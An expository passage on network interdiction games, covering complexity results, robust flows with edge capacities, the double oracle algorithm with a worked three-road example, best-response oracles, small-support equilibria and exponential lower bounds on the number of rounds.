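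The interdictor has a budget of 1, and every edge costs 2 to interdict except a waiting loop at the destination, so the interdictor has no useful move. As in the knapsack proof for additive payoffs, one player faces a hard optimisation problem alone, so the result shows little about how much difficulty the contest adds.

Neither proof covers the case of static checkpoints and a single traveller. The patrol proof is based on deciding whether the interdictor can stop every route. With k static checkpoints of equal cost, this is easy to decide, because the interdictor can stop every route exactly when some cut between the start nodes and the targets has at most k edges. A hardness proof for this case would have to use intermediate capture probabilities.

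Jain and colleagues prove hardness only for best responses, and Jain, Conitzer and Tambe cite that result in a later paper. There seems to be no published proof that computing an equilibrium is NP-hard for static checkpoints and targets of unequal worth, so the question may still be open.

### Sending goods through edges with limited capacity

More is known about a path player who divides goods among many routes and has to respect a capacity on each edge. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, compare three versions of this game, in each of which the interdictor removes k edges. (They write Γ for k.)

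- In the *visible* version, the path player sees which edges are gone and then sends as much as possible through the rest.
- In the *arc-based* version, the path player fixes the amount on each edge beforehand. After the attack, goods may switch routes at a node, provided that no edge carries more than planned.
- In the *path-based* version, the path player fixes entire routes, and all goods on a route are lost if the interdictor removes any of its edges. This is the capture payoff with capacities.

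In the last two versions, the interdictor randomises, but the path player does not need to because a flow already spreads the goods over several routes.

One of their examples shows how the three versions differ. Twelve edges of capacity 1 and one edge of capacity 18 lead from the start to a middle node, and three edges of unlimited capacity lead from there to the end. The interdictor removes two edges.

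| Version | Amount that arrives | Interdictor's optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 11 | Remove the large edge and one small edge |
| Arc-based | 10 | Remove two of the last three edges at random |
| Path-based | 8 | Remove the large edge and one of the last three at random |

In the arc-based version, the path player sends all 30 units, 10 on each of the last three edges. If the interdictor removes the large edge and one of the last three, the 12 units on the small edges can still get through by switching to the remaining two. In the path-based version, one optimal plan also sends all 30 units, splitting both the 18 units from the large edge and the 12 from the small ones evenly among the last three edges. The same removal then loses a third of the 12 units, because they cannot switch.

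The even split matters because the path player could keep the same amount on every edge but route it differently, sending 10 units from the large edge to the first of the last three edges and 8 to the second, and 2 units from the small edges to the second and 10 to the third. An interdictor who removes the large edge and the third of the last three edges would then let only 2 units through. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one set of edge flows lets through either 1 unit or nothing, depending on how the path player divides it into routes.

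### How much hiding the attack can matter

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the visible version lets through at most k + 1 times as much as either hidden version, and that the arc-based version lets through at most k times as much as the path-based one. Both bounds are tight.

For the bound of k + 1, suppose K edges of capacity 1 lead to a middle node and k + 1 edges of unlimited capacity leave it. If the attack is visible, at least one unlimited edge survives and can carry all the flow, so the interdictor's best attack removes k edges of capacity 1, and K − k units arrive. If the attack is hidden, the interdictor removes k of the k + 1 unlimited edges at random, and only K/(k + 1) units arrive on average. With k = 2 and K = 300, these amounts are 298 and 100, and their ratio approaches k + 1 as K grows.

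The proof of the bound uses a linear program that ignores most of the interdictor's options. The path player chooses a flow and a limit θ on the amount that any edge may carry. Any k edges then carry at most kθ in total, so if the total flow is F, at least F − kθ arrives. The program maximises this guarantee, which we call G. If several values of θ are optimal, we take the largest.

At the optimum, raising θ further would lower the guarantee. This means that some cut limits the flow to F and has fewer than k edges with capacity above θ. If the interdictor removes those edges, the other edges of the cut let through at most F, so the value of the visible game is at most F. There are now two cases:

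- If F ≥ (k + 1)θ, then G = F − kθ is at least F/(k + 1), so the visible value is at most (k + 1)G.
- If F < (k + 1)θ, a similar argument about lowering θ gives a cut of total capacity F, counting at most θ per edge, with exactly k edges of capacity θ or more. Removing these leaves F − kθ, so the visible value is only G.

Since the path player can secure G in both hidden versions, the ratio is at most k + 1.

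The same linear program gives an approximation algorithm for the path-based game. The optimum exceeds G by a factor of at most

1 + ⌊k/2⌋ · ⌈k/2⌉ / (k + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. The factor is 1 for k = 1, so the program is exact there. It is 4/3 for k = 2 and about 3.3 for k = 10. In the example with twelve small edges, the best choice is θ = 6 with a total flow of 18, which guarantees 18 − 12 = 6 units. The true optimum is 8, so the error is exactly the permitted factor of 4/3.

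### A flaw in the hardness proof for two edges

Bertsimas and colleagues also state that the path-based game is NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 2. They rely on a 2007 proof by Du and Chandrasekaran, but *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow* (Disser and Matuschke, 2017) shows that this proof is wrong.

The proof concerns the interdictor's linear program. The interdictor chooses a probability z(S) for each set S of k edges and a price y(e) for each edge. If u(e) is the capacity of edge e, the program is

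minimise Σ_e u(e) y(e)
subject to Σ_{e ∈ f} y(e) + Σ z(S) over all S that hit f ≥ 1 for every path f,
Σ_S z(S) = 1, y(e) ≥ 0 and z(S) ≥ 0.

For k = 2 the program has a manageable number of variables but a constraint for every path. Checking the constraints means looking for a path whose total price plus capture probability is below 1, which is a best-response problem for the path player. Du and Chandrasekaran correctly prove that this problem is NP-hard. They then apply the theorem that optimisation and separation are equally hard, and conclude that solving the program is also NP-hard.

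The theorem implies only that optimising arbitrary linear objectives over these constraints is hard, whereas the actual program has a special objective that contains the prices y(e) but not the probabilities z(S). Disser and Matuschke also point out that every network in the flawed proof has a cut of only two edges. An interdictor who can remove two edges blocks every path, so the value of each of these games is 0. The maximum cut reduction above also produces games in which a best response is hard to compute but an equilibrium is obvious.

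Disser and Matuschke give a new proof for the case where the number k grows with the network. It starts from the clique problem, the first section's example of finding a group of q mutual friends. They build a network where some routes carry so much that the interdictor has to stop all of them. It can stop a person's routes with fewer removals near the start or more removals near the end. Stopping two friends' routes near the end also stops the routes that belong to their friendship, which saves two removals. The interdictor has enough removals to use the second option for q people, and it saves the most if they are all friends. Another part of the network ensures that the path player's optimal flow uses one particular edge exactly when q mutual friends exist.

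These networks have only polynomially many routes, so the path player can find a best response by trying each one. The difficulty comes from the number of interdiction sets. For fixed k, the interdiction sets are few enough to list, but the routes may not be. Disser and Matuschke leave open whether the game is NP-hard for a fixed k of 2 or more.

The hardness depends on the capacities. If every capacity is 1, any maximum flow is optimal and c − k units arrive, by the same argument as for a single target without capacities. Allowing one other, much larger capacity makes the problem NP-hard when k is part of the input.

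Disser and Matuschke prove that the problem is NP-hard for k = 2 if the path player can only send whole units, such as trucks that cannot be split between routes, even if no capacity exceeds 3. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this version can guarantee an approximation factor below 3/2, whereas the linear program achieves 4/3 when goods are divisible. Disser and Matuschke also solve the whole-unit version in polynomial time for every k if no capacity exceeds 2.

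## The double oracle algorithm

A game can have an equilibrium that uses only a few dozen routes and interdiction sets, even when its payoff table is too large to write down. The double oracle algorithm searches for such an equilibrium. It solves a small version of the game, finds each player's best response among all pure strategies, adds these responses to the small game and repeats.

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches for it with hidden sensors. In one example, the opponent can put a sensor in any of 4 places, facing any of 8 directions. At equilibrium, 4 of these 32 placements account for 99% of the probability.

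### The steps

1. Give each player a short list of pure strategies. One arbitrary path and one arbitrary interdiction set are enough.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. The linear program from the first section gives a pair of equilibrium strategies x and y for this small game, along with its value w.
3. Call the path player's *oracle*, a subroutine that finds a best response f* to y among all the paths in the network.
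4. Call the interdictor's oracle, which finds a best response S* to x among all the interdiction sets within the budget.
5. Compute the equilibrium gap, u(x, S*) − u(f*, y). If it is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return x and y.
6. Otherwise add f* and S* to the players' lists and go back to step 2.

Each round adds at most one strategy to each list, so after 100 rounds the restricted game has at most 101 × 101 entries, however large the full table is. Solving it takes little time, so the oracles take up most of the running time.

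### Column generation and row generation

The path player's linear program has a variable for every path and a constraint for every interdiction set. In its coefficient matrix, each variable is a column and each constraint is a row. The restricted game keeps only some of these columns and rows.

*Column generation* is a standard method for linear programs with too many variables to list. *Selected Topics in Column Generation* (Lübbecke and Desrosiers, 2005) explains it with the problem of cutting wide rolls of paper into the widths customers have ordered, using as few rolls as possible. The program has one variable for each possible cutting pattern. The method first solves the program with only a few patterns, and the dual variables give each width a value, measured in rolls. It then looks for a pattern whose pieces are together worth more than one roll, which is a knapsack problem. If it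 finds one, it adds the pattern and solves the program again. When no such pattern exists, the current solution is optimal for the full program.

In the path player's program, the interdictor's probabilities y(S) serve as the prices. The *reduced cost* of a path f, which measures how the objective changes as f enters the solution, is u(f, y) − w. It is negative exactly when u(f, y), the cost of f against y, is less than w, the value of the restricted game. The path player's oracle finds the path with the smallest reduced cost.

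The interdictor's oracle generates rows. Each interdiction set S not yet on the list corresponds to a missing constraint, which the current solution violates if u(x, S) > w. The oracle finds the set with the largest violation. In the interdictor's linear program, which is the dual, the sets are the columns and the paths are the rows. This is why Jain and colleagues equate the double oracle algorithm with combined column and constraint generation.

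If one player has few strategies, the solver can include them all and generate only the other player's. With a single checkpoint on a map of 600 edges, for example, the program has only 600 constraints, so the solver needs to generate only paths. McMahan and colleagues call this the single oracle algorithm and derive it from Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting up linear programs. It becomes impractical as the opponent's options multiply. Placing two sensors among 100 possible locations gives 4,950 combinations, and storing a cost for every part of the building under each combination can take too much memory.

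In ordinary column generation, every constraint is present from the start, so the value of the restricted program is an upper bound on the true value. In the double oracle algorithm, w alone is not a bound in either direction, because missing paths raise it by leaving the path player fewer options, while missing interdiction sets lower it.

### Why the algorithm ends at an equilibrium

The oracles provide the bounds that w does not. The value v of the full game is the largest expected cost that the interdictor can guarantee, so no strategy y guarantees more than v. It is also the smallest expected cost to which the path player can limit the game, so no strategy x guarantees less than v. In every round, therefore,

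u(f*, y) ≤ v ≤ u(x, S*).

The restricted value w lies in the same interval. The best path on the list gives a value of w, so the path player's best response among all paths gives at most w. By the same argument, the interdictor's best response among all its strategies gives at least w.

If the gap is positive, then u(f*, y) < w or u(x, S*) > w. Because y is optimal in the restricted game, u(f, y) ≥ w for every path f on the list, so f* is new if u(f*, y) < w. Similarly, S* is new if u(x, S*) > w. Every round with a positive gap therefore adds at least one new pure strategy. There are finitely many pure strategies, so the gap reaches zero after finitely many rounds, and (x, y) is then an equilibrium of the full game.

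The proof does not rule out that the algorithm lists every strategy before it stops. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct games where it needs exponentially many rounds.

McMahan and colleagues first state a different stopping rule, which ends the algorithm when both best responses are already on the lists. Ties can delay this, because if several paths have the same cost, the oracle may return one that is not on the list even though x and y are already an equilibrium. The gap is then zero, so a test based on the gap stops the algorithm at once. McMahan and colleagues recommend such a test in practice.

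### The three roads, round by round

In the three-road example, the roads have travel costs 1, 2 and 3, and the path player incurs a penalty of 4 for using the road that the interdictor hits. Both lists start with road 1 only. The probabilities in the table are for roads 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Round | Path player's list | Interdictor's list | Path player's strategy x | Interdictor's strategy y | Restricted value w | Bounds on v |
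|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | [2, 5] |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | [2, 6] |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | 3.5 | [3, 3.5] |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | 3 | [3, 7] |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/12, 4/12, 1/12 | 10/3 | [10/3, 10/3] |

In round 1, the path player takes road 1 and the interdictor attacks it, so the path player's cost is 5. The interdictor has no better response. The path player's best response to an attack on road 1 is road 2, which has a cost of 2, so the algorithm adds road 2 to the path player's list.

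In round 2, the path player moves entirely to road 2, which the interdictor cannot hit in the restricted game. Hitting road 2 in the full game raises the cost to 6, so the algorithm adds road 2 to the interdictor's list.

In round 3, the path player splits evenly between roads 1 and 2, the interdictor mixes between hitting those two roads, and the value of the restricted game is 3.5. No interdiction does better against the path player's mix. But road 3 would lower the path player's expected loss to 3, because the interdictor never hits it, so the path player's oracle adds it.

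Round 4 repeats the pattern of round 2. The path player always takes road 3, and the interdictor's best response in the full game is to hit that road, for a payoff of 7. The interdictor has other optimal strategies in this restricted game, but all of them give a lower bound of 3. In round 5 the restricted game is the full game, and both bounds equal 10/3. The algorithm saves no work on a game this small, because both lists end up complete.

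Over the five rounds, the gap is 3, 4, 0.5, 4 and 0. It widens whenever one player gains a strategy that the opponent cannot counter with the strategies in the restricted game. Each bound remains valid after its round, so the algorithm can keep the highest lower bound L and the lowest upper bound U found so far, and the distance between these two never grows. After each of the five rounds in turn, [L, U] is [2, 5], [2, 5], [3, 3.5], [3, 3.5] and the single value 10/3.

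The same applies to the strategies that produced the bounds. Suppose that time runs out after round 4. The path player should use the even split from round 3, which guarantees an expected cost of at most 3.5, rather than the latest strategy, which always takes road 3 and could cost 7. In general, the algorithm can store the path player's strategy that produced U and the interdictor's strategy that produced L. This pair has a gap of exactly U − L, even if the two strategies come from different rounds.

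*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the algorithm so that the gap never widens. Each round solves two restricted games, each of which limits one player to their current list while the other may use any strategy. Lengthening a player's list therefore can't worsen that player's best guarantee. In the paper's three-strategy example, the gap rises from 2 to 4 under the standard algorithm but falls from 2 to 4/3 under the new one. In the example with three roads, the path player in round 2 would split evenly between roads 1 and 2 and guarantee 3.5 instead of risking 6.

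The drawback is that one player in each restricted game keeps the full set of strategies. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that such games can be too large to solve directly. In a path-versus-interdiction game, each would generally need its own series of oracle calls. Storing the best strategies found so far adds almost no overhead and also ensures that the reported gap never grows, although it may give a worse pair of strategies at a given round.

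### Oracles for additive payoffs

Under the additive payoff, an oracle needs only the opponent's edge probabilities. The path player's oracle computes the interdiction probabilities h(e) from y and finds the shortest path when each edge has the length

ℓ(e) = T(e) + P(e) h(e).

In round 3 above, the lengths of the three roads are 1 + 4 · 5/8 = 3.5, 2 + 4 · 3/8 = 3.5 and 3, so the oracle returns road 3.

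All the lengths are positive, so Dijkstra's algorithm applies. On a large map, the A* algorithm can be faster. It explores nodes in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the end node, and it still finds a shortest path if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Černý and colleagues point out that an estimate that meets this condition for the travel costs T(e) also meets it for the lengths ℓ(e), because expected penalties only make edges longer. If travel costs are distances in kilometres, for example, the straight-line distance to the end node works in every round.

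Because the path player's list contains complete routes, the algorithm can also handle forbidden turns. The oracle can search a graph whose nodes are the road segments and whose edges are the permitted turns. Every route on the list, and therefore in the final mixed strategy, then avoids the forbidden turns. A planner can also use existing routing software as the oracle if it accepts new edge lengths in each round.

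The interdictor's oracle computes the edge probabilities r(e) from x and solves the knapsack problem

maximise Σ_{e ∈ S} P(e) r(e)
subject to Σ_{e ∈ S} C(e) ≤ B.

The interdictor's oracle can use the dynamic program from the section on unequal costs or, if all interdiction costs are equal, pick the edges with the largest values of P(e) r(e).

The upper bound is the path player's total expected cost, so it includes the expected travel cost. The expected travel cost is the same for every interdiction set, so it must not affect which edges the interdictor chooses.

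An implementation that uses the item values printed by Černý and colleagues, which include the travel cost, could stop at the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the only route has two edges with a total travel cost of 11 and penalties of 1 and 5, and the interdictor can hit only one edge. If the interdictor's list starts with the first edge, the restricted value is 11 + 1 = 12. With the printed item values, the oracle returns the first edge again. The path player has no other route, so the gap appears to be zero and the algorithm stops at 12, although the value of the game is 11 + 5 = 16.

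### The interdictor's oracle for capture payoffs

Under the capture payoff, both best-response problems are NP-hard. Jain and colleagues write each as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can often solve such programs, even though no known algorithm is fast on all of them. The path player now maximises, so its best response gives an upper bound on the value of the game, and the interdictor's best response gives a lower bound.

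For the interdictor, let s(e) be 1 if there is a checkpoint on edge e and 0 otherwise, let c(f) be 1 if the checkpoints catch the path player on path f, and let W(f) be the worth of the target at the end of f. The program is equivalent to

maximise Σ_f x(f) W(f) c(f)
subject to c(f) ≤ Σ_{e ∈ f} s(e) for every path f in the support of x,
Σ_e s(e) ≤ k,
s(e) ∈ {0, 1} for every edge e, and 0 ≤ c(f) ≤ 1 for every path f in the support of x.

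The objective is the expected worth of the attacks that the interdictor stops. The first constraint allows c(f) to be positive only if at least one edge of f has a checkpoint, and the second limits the number of checkpoints to k. The variables c(f) do not have to be declared as integers, because once the checkpoints are fixed, the right-hand side of the first constraint is an integer and maximizing the objective raises c(f) to its upper limit, which is either 0 or 1.

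The upper limit of 1 on c(f) distinguishes this problem from the additive one. Without it, c(f) would equal the number of checkpoints on f, and the interdictor could simply choose the k edges with the largest values of Σ x(f) W(f), summed over the paths through each edge.

The four-edge network from the section on capture payoffs shows the difference. Three parallel edges lead to target 1, worth 1, and a fourth edge leads from there to target 2, worth 2. The interdictor has two checkpoints. Suppose the path player goes to target 2 through the first parallel edge half the time, and to target 1 through the second parallel edge the other half. Without the limit, the solver would choose the two edges on the way to target 2, which have a value of 1 each. Both checkpoints would then cover the same route, and the path player would earn 1/2 on average from the other route. With the limit, a second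 checkpoint on the same route adds nothing, so the solver puts one on each route and stops every attack.

### The path player's oracle for capture payoffs

The path player's program deals with one target t at a time. Let r(e) be 1 if the route uses edge e and 0 otherwise, and let b(S) be 1 if interdiction set S blocks the route. The program is

maximise W(t) · Σ_S y(S) (1 − b(S))
subject to b(S) ≥ r(e) for every set S in the support of y and every edge e in S,
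r a unit flow from the start node to t,
r(e) ∈ {0, 1} for every edge e, and b(S) ≥ 0.

The objective is the target's worth times the probability of reaching it. The first constraint forces b(S) to 1 if the route uses any edge of S. If the route avoids S, the solver sets b(S) to 0, because a larger value would only lower the objective. Since r is a unit flow with values of 0 and 1, it describes a route to t. It may also contain separate loops, but removing them never lowers the payoff.

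If there are several possible sources, an artificial start node with an edge to each makes the choice of source part of the program. The oracle solves the program once for each target and returns the best route it finds.

On the four-edge network, suppose the interdictor blocks the first two parallel edges half the time, and the third parallel edge and the last edge the other half. The best route takes the third parallel edge and continues to target 2. The second interdiction set contains both of the route's edges, but b(S) is still 1, so the route succeeds with probability 1/2 and earns 1 on average.

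In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues combine all targets into one program by adding a variable z(t) for the probability of reaching target t safely. This variable is at most the flow into t and at most 1 − Σ_S y(S) b(S), and the objective becomes Σ_t W(t) z(t). Their interdictor is a moving patrol, so each set S consists of the edges on which one patrol route would intercept the path player. The patrol's oracle requires the patrol's edges to form a path instead of limiting the number of checkpoints.

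### Why the capture programs grow

Under the additive payoff, the opponent's mixed strategy enters the oracle's problem as one number per edge, no matter how many pure strategies it contains. The capture programs, by contrast, grow with the opponent's support. Each path in x adds one variable and one constraint to the interdictor's program, and each interdiction set in y adds one variable and up to k constraints to the path player's program. With 10 checkpoints and 200 interdiction sets, the path player's program has 200 variables b(S) and up to 2,000 constraints linking them to the route.

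The number of integer variables stays at one per edge, but the programs still become harder. A solver typically begins by allowing fractions, then splits the problem into cases until the fractions disappear. This works well if the fractional solutions are close to integer ones, but here they may not be. Suppose that every route must use either an upper or a lower road, and that a set S blocks both, so S stops every route. A fractional solution can put 1/2 on each road and satisfy the constraints with b(S) = 1/2, as if S stopped the path player only half the time. With many interdiction sets, the solver may have to rule out many such solutions.

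In this example the constraint b(S) ≥ r(upper) + r(lower) would remove the false solution, since a route uses only one of the two roads. Černý and colleagues tried several kinds of additional constraints, but none made the solver consistently faster. They also tried to keep the programs small by deleting paths that had not appeared in any restricted equilibrium for more than 50 rounds. They allowed each path to be deleted only once, so that the algorithm could not delete and rediscover the same path forever. Almost no paths qualified for deletion, because different groups of paths worked well together and the algorithm kept returning to each group.

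It helps to update the programs between rounds instead of rebuilding them, because the solver can then reuse earlier results. Adding a path doesn't change the existing constraints of the interdictor's program. But in Černý and colleagues' combined program for the path player, the constraints on z(t) contain the interdictor's probabilities y, so these constraints change whenever y does.

### Oracles that do not find the best response

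When an exact best response takes too long to compute, the algorithm can continue with an inexact one. For the additive payoff, it can add any path f with u(f, y) < w. Every path already on the list has a payoff of at least w against y, so f must be new, and the restricted game grows as it would with a best response. For the interdictor, the algorithm can add any set S with u(x, S) > w. It may need more rounds, but each may be much faster.

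However, an improving strategy does not provide a valid bound. The lower bound on v is the cost of the least-cost path against y, and a good path may cost more than that. In round 3 of the three-road example, suppose the path player's oracle is a heuristic that overlooks road 3. Roads 1 and 2 both cost 3.5 against y, and the interdictor's best response is also worth 3.5. The gap therefore appears to be zero, and the algorithm would report 3.5 as the value of the game, but the true lower bound in that round is 3 and the value is 10/3.

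The column generation literature treats this problem the same way. Lübbecke and Desrosiers derive a lower bound by adding the smallest reduced cost to the restricted optimum, and note that this bound is available when the search for a new column is solved to optimality. In the path player's program, the sum is w + (u(f*, y) − w) = u(f*, y), the lower bound from the double oracle algorithm. *A Numerically-safe Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Length-Constrained Cycle Partition Problem* (2026) warns that a heuristic search may miss the smallest reduced cost and produce an invalid bound, and uses the results of such a search only as a starting point for an exact one.

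A mixed-integer solver that runs out of time can still provide a valid bound, because it keeps both the best solution found so far and a proven limit on how good any solution can be. Suppose a restricted capture game has a value of 0.38. The path player's solver stops with a route worth 0.40 and a proof that no route is worth more than 0.43. The interdictor's solver stops with checkpoints that hold the path player to 0.36 and a proof that no set of checkpoints can push the payoff below 0.35. Both strategies improve on 0.38, so the algorithm adds them. The valid bounds on the value of the game are 0.35 and 0.43, so the gap is at most 0.08. The difference between the values of the two solutions found, 0.04, could understate the gap by half.

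Such bounds are easy to obtain for the knapsack problem. If an approximation algorithm guarantees at least 99% of the best total penalty and finds a set worth 9.9, no set can be worth more than 10. The fractional version of the problem also gives an upper bound. In the earlier example with penalties of 6, 5 and 5, this bound was 12, while the best interdiction set was worth 11. The resulting bound on the game is valid, though it may be too loose to bring the gap below a small tolerance.

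Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Double Oracle* that if each oracle always comes within δ of a best response, the algorithm converges to a δ-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than δ by switching. This holds because, when neither oracle can improve on w, the best path costs at least w − δ and the best interdiction set is worth at most w + δ. The gap between these two values can therefore be as large as 2δ, even if it looks like zero from the oracles' answers.

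The restricted game does not have to be solved exactly either. If the oracles are exact, the bounds hold for any pair of mixed strategies, including an approximate solution of the restricted game. But the argument that every round adds a new strategy depends on x and y being optimal for the current lists. If both oracles return strategies already in the lists while the gap is still positive, the algorithm has to solve the restricted game more accurately.

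For their layered graphs, Černý and colleagues stop each oracle after one second and add whatever strategy it has found. They observe that the solver often finds a good solution quickly and spends most of its time proving that nothing better exists. Every 20 rounds they let the solver finish, and they never end the algorithm based on an unfinished search. If the apparent gap falls to about ten times the tolerance, they double the time limit and let the solver continue from where it stopped, until the gap grows again or the solver proves that it is small.

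The same division of labour is common in vehicle routing, where a column is a delivery route. *Imperfect Is Perfect* (2026) starts with fast heuristic searches for new routes and switches to exact searches later, because a heuristic search cannot prove that the solution is optimal. Its improvements mostly shorten the heuristic stages, so exact searches grow from 15% to 61% of the column generation's running time. The paper moves these searches to graphics processors to speed them up.

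Exact searches may be unavoidable even in games where both oracles' problems are NP-hard. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) suggests the same method for a game about attacks on networks, and proves that finding a best response to a mixed strategy is NP-hard for both the attacker and the defender. A heuristic could still find improving strategies, but its failure to find more would not prove that the players had reached an equilibrium.

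## How many rounds are needed, and methods with guaranteed bounds

The double oracle algorithm adds at most one pure strategy per player in each round, so it cannot reach an exact equilibrium until the players' lists contain the supports of some equilibrium. If every equilibrium of a game mixes a million routes, the algorithm needs about a million rounds. This cannot happen under the additive payoff on a road map of ordinary size, because some equilibrium always has small supports. Under the capture payoff, only an approximate equilibrium with small supports is guaranteed to exist.

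### Equilibria with small supports

As noted in the section on unequal interdiction costs, the interdictor never needs to mix more than m + 1 interdiction sets under the additive payoff, where m is the number of edges. To see why, write each set as a list of m zeros and ones, and suppose that a mixed strategy y uses more than m + 1 sets. With that many points in m dimensions, there are always numbers c(S), not all zero, that satisfy

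Σ_S c(S) = 0 and Σ_{S containing e} c(S) = 0 for every edge e.

Replacing each y(S) by y(S) − t · c(S) changes neither the total probability nor any edge probability. As t grows from zero, the probability of some set S reaches zero, and the interdictor stops using that set. The interdictor can repeat this until at most m + 1 sets remain.

The path player needs even fewer pure strategies, because the flow must balance at every node. In a connected network with n nodes and m edges, n − 1 of the balance equations are independent, so the flows have only m − n + 1 dimensions and m − n + 2 routes are enough. On a map with 250 nodes and 600 edges, the limit is 352 routes, compared with 600 from flow decomposition.

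Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, makes a similar count for a smuggler who chooses one of several border checkpoints while the interdictor equips some of them with radiation detectors. With 100 checkpoints and 20 detectors there are about 5 × 10²⁰ deployments, but some optimal strategy mixes at most 100 of them. (Nehme gives a limit of one less than the number of checkpoints. That is slightly too low, since with two checkpoints and one perfect detector the interdictor has to mix both deployments.)

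Under the capture payoff, the argument fails because two mixed strategies with the same edge probabilities can catch the path player at different rates. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove a weaker result that holds for every zero-sum game, and Althöfer found it independently. Let N be the number of the opponent's pure strategies and Δ the difference between the largest and the smallest payoff. If

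k ≥ ln N / (2ε²),

then a player has a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repetitions, such that choosing from it uniformly at random guarantees a payoff within εΔ of the value.

In the proof, the interdictor draws k interdiction sets independently from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any fixed path, the expected payoff of each set is at least as good for the interdictor as the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the probability that the average payoff over the k sets is worse than the value by εΔ or more is at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/N if k exceeds ln N / (2ε²). There are N paths, so the probability of a shortfall this large against at least one of them is less than 1. Some choice of k sets must therefore avoid such a shortfall against every path.

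A simple path is a set of edges, so N is at most 2^m and ln N is at most m ln 2. On a map with 600 edges, the interdictor can come within 10% of the payoff range with about 20,800 interdiction sets. If the interdictor places 10 checkpoints, there are about 1.5 × 10²¹ possible placements, but the path player needs only about 2,440 routes for the same accuracy. The proof doesn't show how to find these interdiction sets or routes, because it starts from an optimal strategy, which may be unknown.

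### Why small supports do not guarantee few rounds

The double oracle algorithm may also add many strategies that the final equilibrium never uses. Zhang and Sandholm construct extreme cases from *stochastic games*, in which the players' actions at each step determine the next state of the game. A pure strategy is a complete plan for all the steps, so a game with about k states can have 2^k pure strategies.

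In their *guess-the-string game*, one player writes down k binary digits and the other tries to guess all of them. Each player's only equilibrium strategy is to choose uniformly among all 2^k strings, so the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds to find it. It needs far fewer to find a good approximation. The first player adds a new string to its list, the second adds the same string in the next round, and so on. Once both lists contain the same t strings, the guesser is right with probability 1/t, and the first player could lower that probability by only 1/t by switching to a new string.

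In the *bigger-number game*, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one, and the loser loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number. Suppose both players' lists start with only 0. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins 2 points and any other number wins at most 1. In the next round both players choose 1, and the best response is 2. The algorithm continues adding one number at a time until it reaches the largest. In every round before the last, each player could gain 2 points by switching to the next number, so accepting an approximate equilibrium saves no time.

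A random start helps little. With k = 20, it puts both starting numbers in the lower half with probability 1/4, and the algorithm then needs at least 524,288 rounds to find a pure-strategy equilibrium.

Some of Zhang and Sandholm's bounds depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. If every win is worth 1 point, all numbers above the opponent's are equally good responses. The algorithm would finish almost at once if the oracle returned the largest, so it takes many rounds only if the oracle always returns the smallest. Another of their games draws one of k small games at random, and each player must decide in advance how to play each one.

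| Zero-sum game | Smallest equilibrium support per player | Assumptions behind the exponential bound |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-the-string | 2^k | None |
| Bigger-number | 1 | Random start |
| Bigger-number, with every win worth 1 | 1 | Random start, worst choice among tied best responses |
| One of k small games at random | 2 | Worst start, worst choice among tied best responses and tied restricted equilibria |

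Zhang and Sandholm point out that the last bound no longer holds if the algorithm adds a response only when it improves the player's payoff by some minimum amount. The other bounds still hold.

### Network games that need exponentially long lists

None of these constructions is a path-versus-interdiction game, but some network games have the same payoff table as the guess-the-string game. *Modelling Network Resilience* studies *graph division games*, where a defender places controllers on some nodes of a network and an attacker deletes some nodes. A node survives if it is still connected to a controller. Suppose the network has 2n nodes, all connected to one another, and each player chooses n of them. The n undeleted nodes all survive unless the attacker deleted exactly the nodes with controllers, in which case none do. The attacker is therefore guessing the defender's set of n nodes, and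 both players have to mix uniformly over all such sets. With 20 nodes there are 184,756 sets, so column generation needs about that many rounds.

Only the exact equilibrium requires so much work, as in the guess-the-string game. A defender who mixes any 100 of the sets saves at least 9.9 of the 10 remaining nodes on average.

The same construction works for a moving patrol. In the layered graphs from the earlier sections, the patrol and the path player pass through k stages at the same time, each choosing an upper or a lower road at every stage. The patrol catches the path player if they ever use the same road, so every patrol route leaves exactly one safe route, which takes the opposite road at all k stages. The value of the game is 1/2^k, and each player must mix all 2^k routes uniformly to achieve it. Exact double oracle can therefore take exponentially many rounds for moving patrols under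 the capture payoff. But a patrol that mixes 100 different routes uniformly already limits the probability of escape to 1%.

For static interdiction sets, there seems to be no published exponential lower bound under either payoff. The bigger-number game does not translate easily to this setting because the first digit where two numbers differ determines which is bigger, whereas both payoff rules count a hit on an edge regardless of what happened on earlier edges.

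Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove a lower bound for algorithms that access an N × N game only through best-response oracles and lookups of individual payoffs. Even if each query takes only one step, no such algorithm can reliably approximate the game's value to within a quarter of the payoff range in fewer than about √N steps, which is 2^(k/2) when each player has 2^k strategies. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) extends the bound to games whose only payoffs are −1 and 1.

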